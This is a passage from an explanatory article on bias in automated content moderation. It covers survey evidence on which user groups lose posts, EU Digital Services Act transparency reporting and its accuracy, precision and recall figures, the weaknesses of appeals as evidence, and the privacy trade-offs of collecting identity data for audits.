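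These counts don't show whether the reweighted classifier treats identity groups worse than everyone else, because Surana doesn't report how many harmless background comments scored above 0.99. They also come from one trained classifier per method, and another training run might give different comments the highest scores. Some of the "harmless" labels are also debatable. One listed comment says that anyone who makes a racist remark "needs to taste trash himself", and many moderators would remove it.

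No site removed any of these comments, and the counts group comments by the identity they mention rather than by who wrote them, so they cannot show how often sites remove posts by gay people.

### Do platforms remove more from some groups?

The best-known evidence on removals by author group is a 2021 survey of 909 social media users by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. Respondents reported whether a site had removed their content or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

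| Respondents | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black respondents also reported losing accounts more often than white respondents (16% compared with 10%). After adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and politics, Haimson and colleagues found that the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender respondents as for others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 5.1. The odds were 1.4 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents, but the confidence interval just includes 1, so that difference could be due to chance.

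A higher removal rate is not necessarily a higher error rate. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed 207 accounts of removals from transgender, Black and conservative users. Among transgender respondents, 21% described having content removed as "adult" although it followed the site's rules, compared with 3% of conservatives. Among conservatives, 20% described losing clearly false information, compared with 3% of transgender respondents. Among Black respondents, 11% described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers did not see the posts themselves, but if the users' descriptions are accurate, sites made more mistakes about transgender users, while many removals from conservatives enforced the rules as written.

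None of this isolates uncertainty as the cause. About 23% of the respondents who had lost content thought that another user acting as a moderator had removed it, and 14% didn't know who had. Other possible causes include hostile users who report posts, rules against nudity and classifiers for images. The statistical models also don't adjust for how often people post, although people who post more have more content that could be removed. The respondents couldn't see a classifier's score. Mayworm et al. describe how users develop "folk theories" to explain removals that platforms don't explain clearly.

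Official records are much larger but no better for this purpose. When a moderation decision restricts a user, the platform must submit a record of it to a public EU database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The records don't identify users or posts, so no one can sort them by demographic group.

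Platforms' moderation records don't reliably show whether a machine made the decision. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, though it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, though their transparency reports describe extensive automation. Without that information, researchers can't tell confident classifier errors from moderators' mistakes.

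To isolate the effect of uncertainty, a platform would need a random sample of comments, including those it left online, with a record of each one's score, whether it went to human review, and the final decision. People who don't know the scores would then judge the comments again. If harmless comments from one group scored above the removal threshold more often than those from other groups, and the platform removed them without review, the classifier's misplaced confidence would be the cause of the extra removals. No platform appears to have published such a study by demographic group.

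### What European law makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring these figures (Council of the European Union, 2022). Under Article 15, all but small companies must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. Neither article mentions demographic groups.

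In the reporting template of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), the European Commission asks companies for accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught). It also asks them to describe, "where possible", how these vary between groups "such as demographic categories". But this second request is part of a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters, so a company can omit the comparison without leaving a blank cell in any table.

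The first reports on the common template cover July to December 2025. They were due at the end of February, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues describe figures in these reports by language or country, but none by demographic group. Their analysis concentrates on the numerical files, so a platform may have discussed differences between groups in its free text, but the reports appear to contain no such figures that outsiders could compare.

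The overall figures show how little a single accuracy number reveals:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

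Taken at face value, Facebook's figures mean that its systems are never wrong but miss almost half of all violations. Both can be true because nearly everything people post is harmless, so the overall error rate rounds to zero. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) had warned in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that accuracy is unsuitable for rare violations, and that the law doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct. Precision and recall are more informative, but each platform chooses its own sample and decides which labels count as correct, so the table can't show that X moderates better than Facebook.

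Language is a poor substitute for demographic group because an error rate for German combines the comments of everyone who writes in German, whatever their religion or ethnicity. Compliance was also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

Meta also publishes error rates outside the template. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at about one in ten, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of this year. These are global averages, so they would barely change even if half the removals affecting a small group were wrong. Meta is also unlikely to look for such gaps as closely as it once did, since it has disbanded its Civil Rights team, according to Tech Policy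 Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*.

Appeals can't fill the gap because, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, willingness to appeal varies between groups. Davy calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". In the queue of 10,000 comments, the site wrongly removed 102 comments about women and 105 about Muslims. If 30% of the wrongly removed comments about women were successfully appealed, but only 10% of those about Muslims, the site would count about 31 mistakes for women and 10 for Muslims. It would conclude that its classifier was harsher on women, the group it in fact treated better.

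Appeals still help individuals. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a comment must give the author a reason and say whether it used automation. It must also offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint. People who reported a comment can also complain if the platform leaves it up, but the reporting procedure is for content they consider illegal, and many insults are legal. An author whose comment is waiting in a queue may have no such rights, because the platform has not yet decided that it breaks a rule.

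Users can then turn to an independent dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly pursue cases they expect to win, so this figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. Platforms don't have to follow the rulings, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre is still pushing them to disclose consistently whether they carry out its decisions.

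### The risk of collecting identity data

Measuring errors by author group requires knowing who belongs to which group, and there are good reasons for platforms not to have this information. A list of gay, Muslim or transgender users could leak, a government could demand it, or the company might use it for advertising. The people most at risk from a leak often belong to the groups the audit is meant to protect. Guessing identity from names or writing style avoids having to ask users, but it misidentifies some people and exposes others who had chosen not to say.

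Much of the work arguably needs no data about users. A site should start by counting wrongful removals among comments that mention each group, although this can't replace a study of the people who write the comments.

An audit of how moderation affects comment authors needs only a sample of users. Suppose the true rates of wrongful removal are 7% for one group and 1.5% for another, as in the worked queue. With 600 harmless comments from each group, written by many different people, the expected gap of 5.5 points would be almost five times its standard error. Volunteers could give their identity to an outside body, which would match it with the platform's decisions, return only totals and then delete the records, so the platform would never need to see who belonged to which group.

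This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The outside body's data could leak too, and the people whom moderation harms most may be the least likely to volunteer. Small counts can also identify people. If the auditors withheld every count below ten, a common precaution, they couldn't publish a result like Surana's four comments out of 94. They could combine several months of data, but they would then take longer to detect a sudden failure after a model update.

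The strongest argument for collecting identity data is that people are also harmed without it. Haimson and colleagues had to rely on users' memories because researchers outside the companies can't see moderation logs. As long as that is the best evidence available, a platform can't confirm or refute a group's complaint that it loses more harmless posts than other groups do. For large groups, a voluntary sample of identity data held outside the platform is a reasonable compromise. For very small groups, the privacy risk may outweigh the value of evidence from so few comments.
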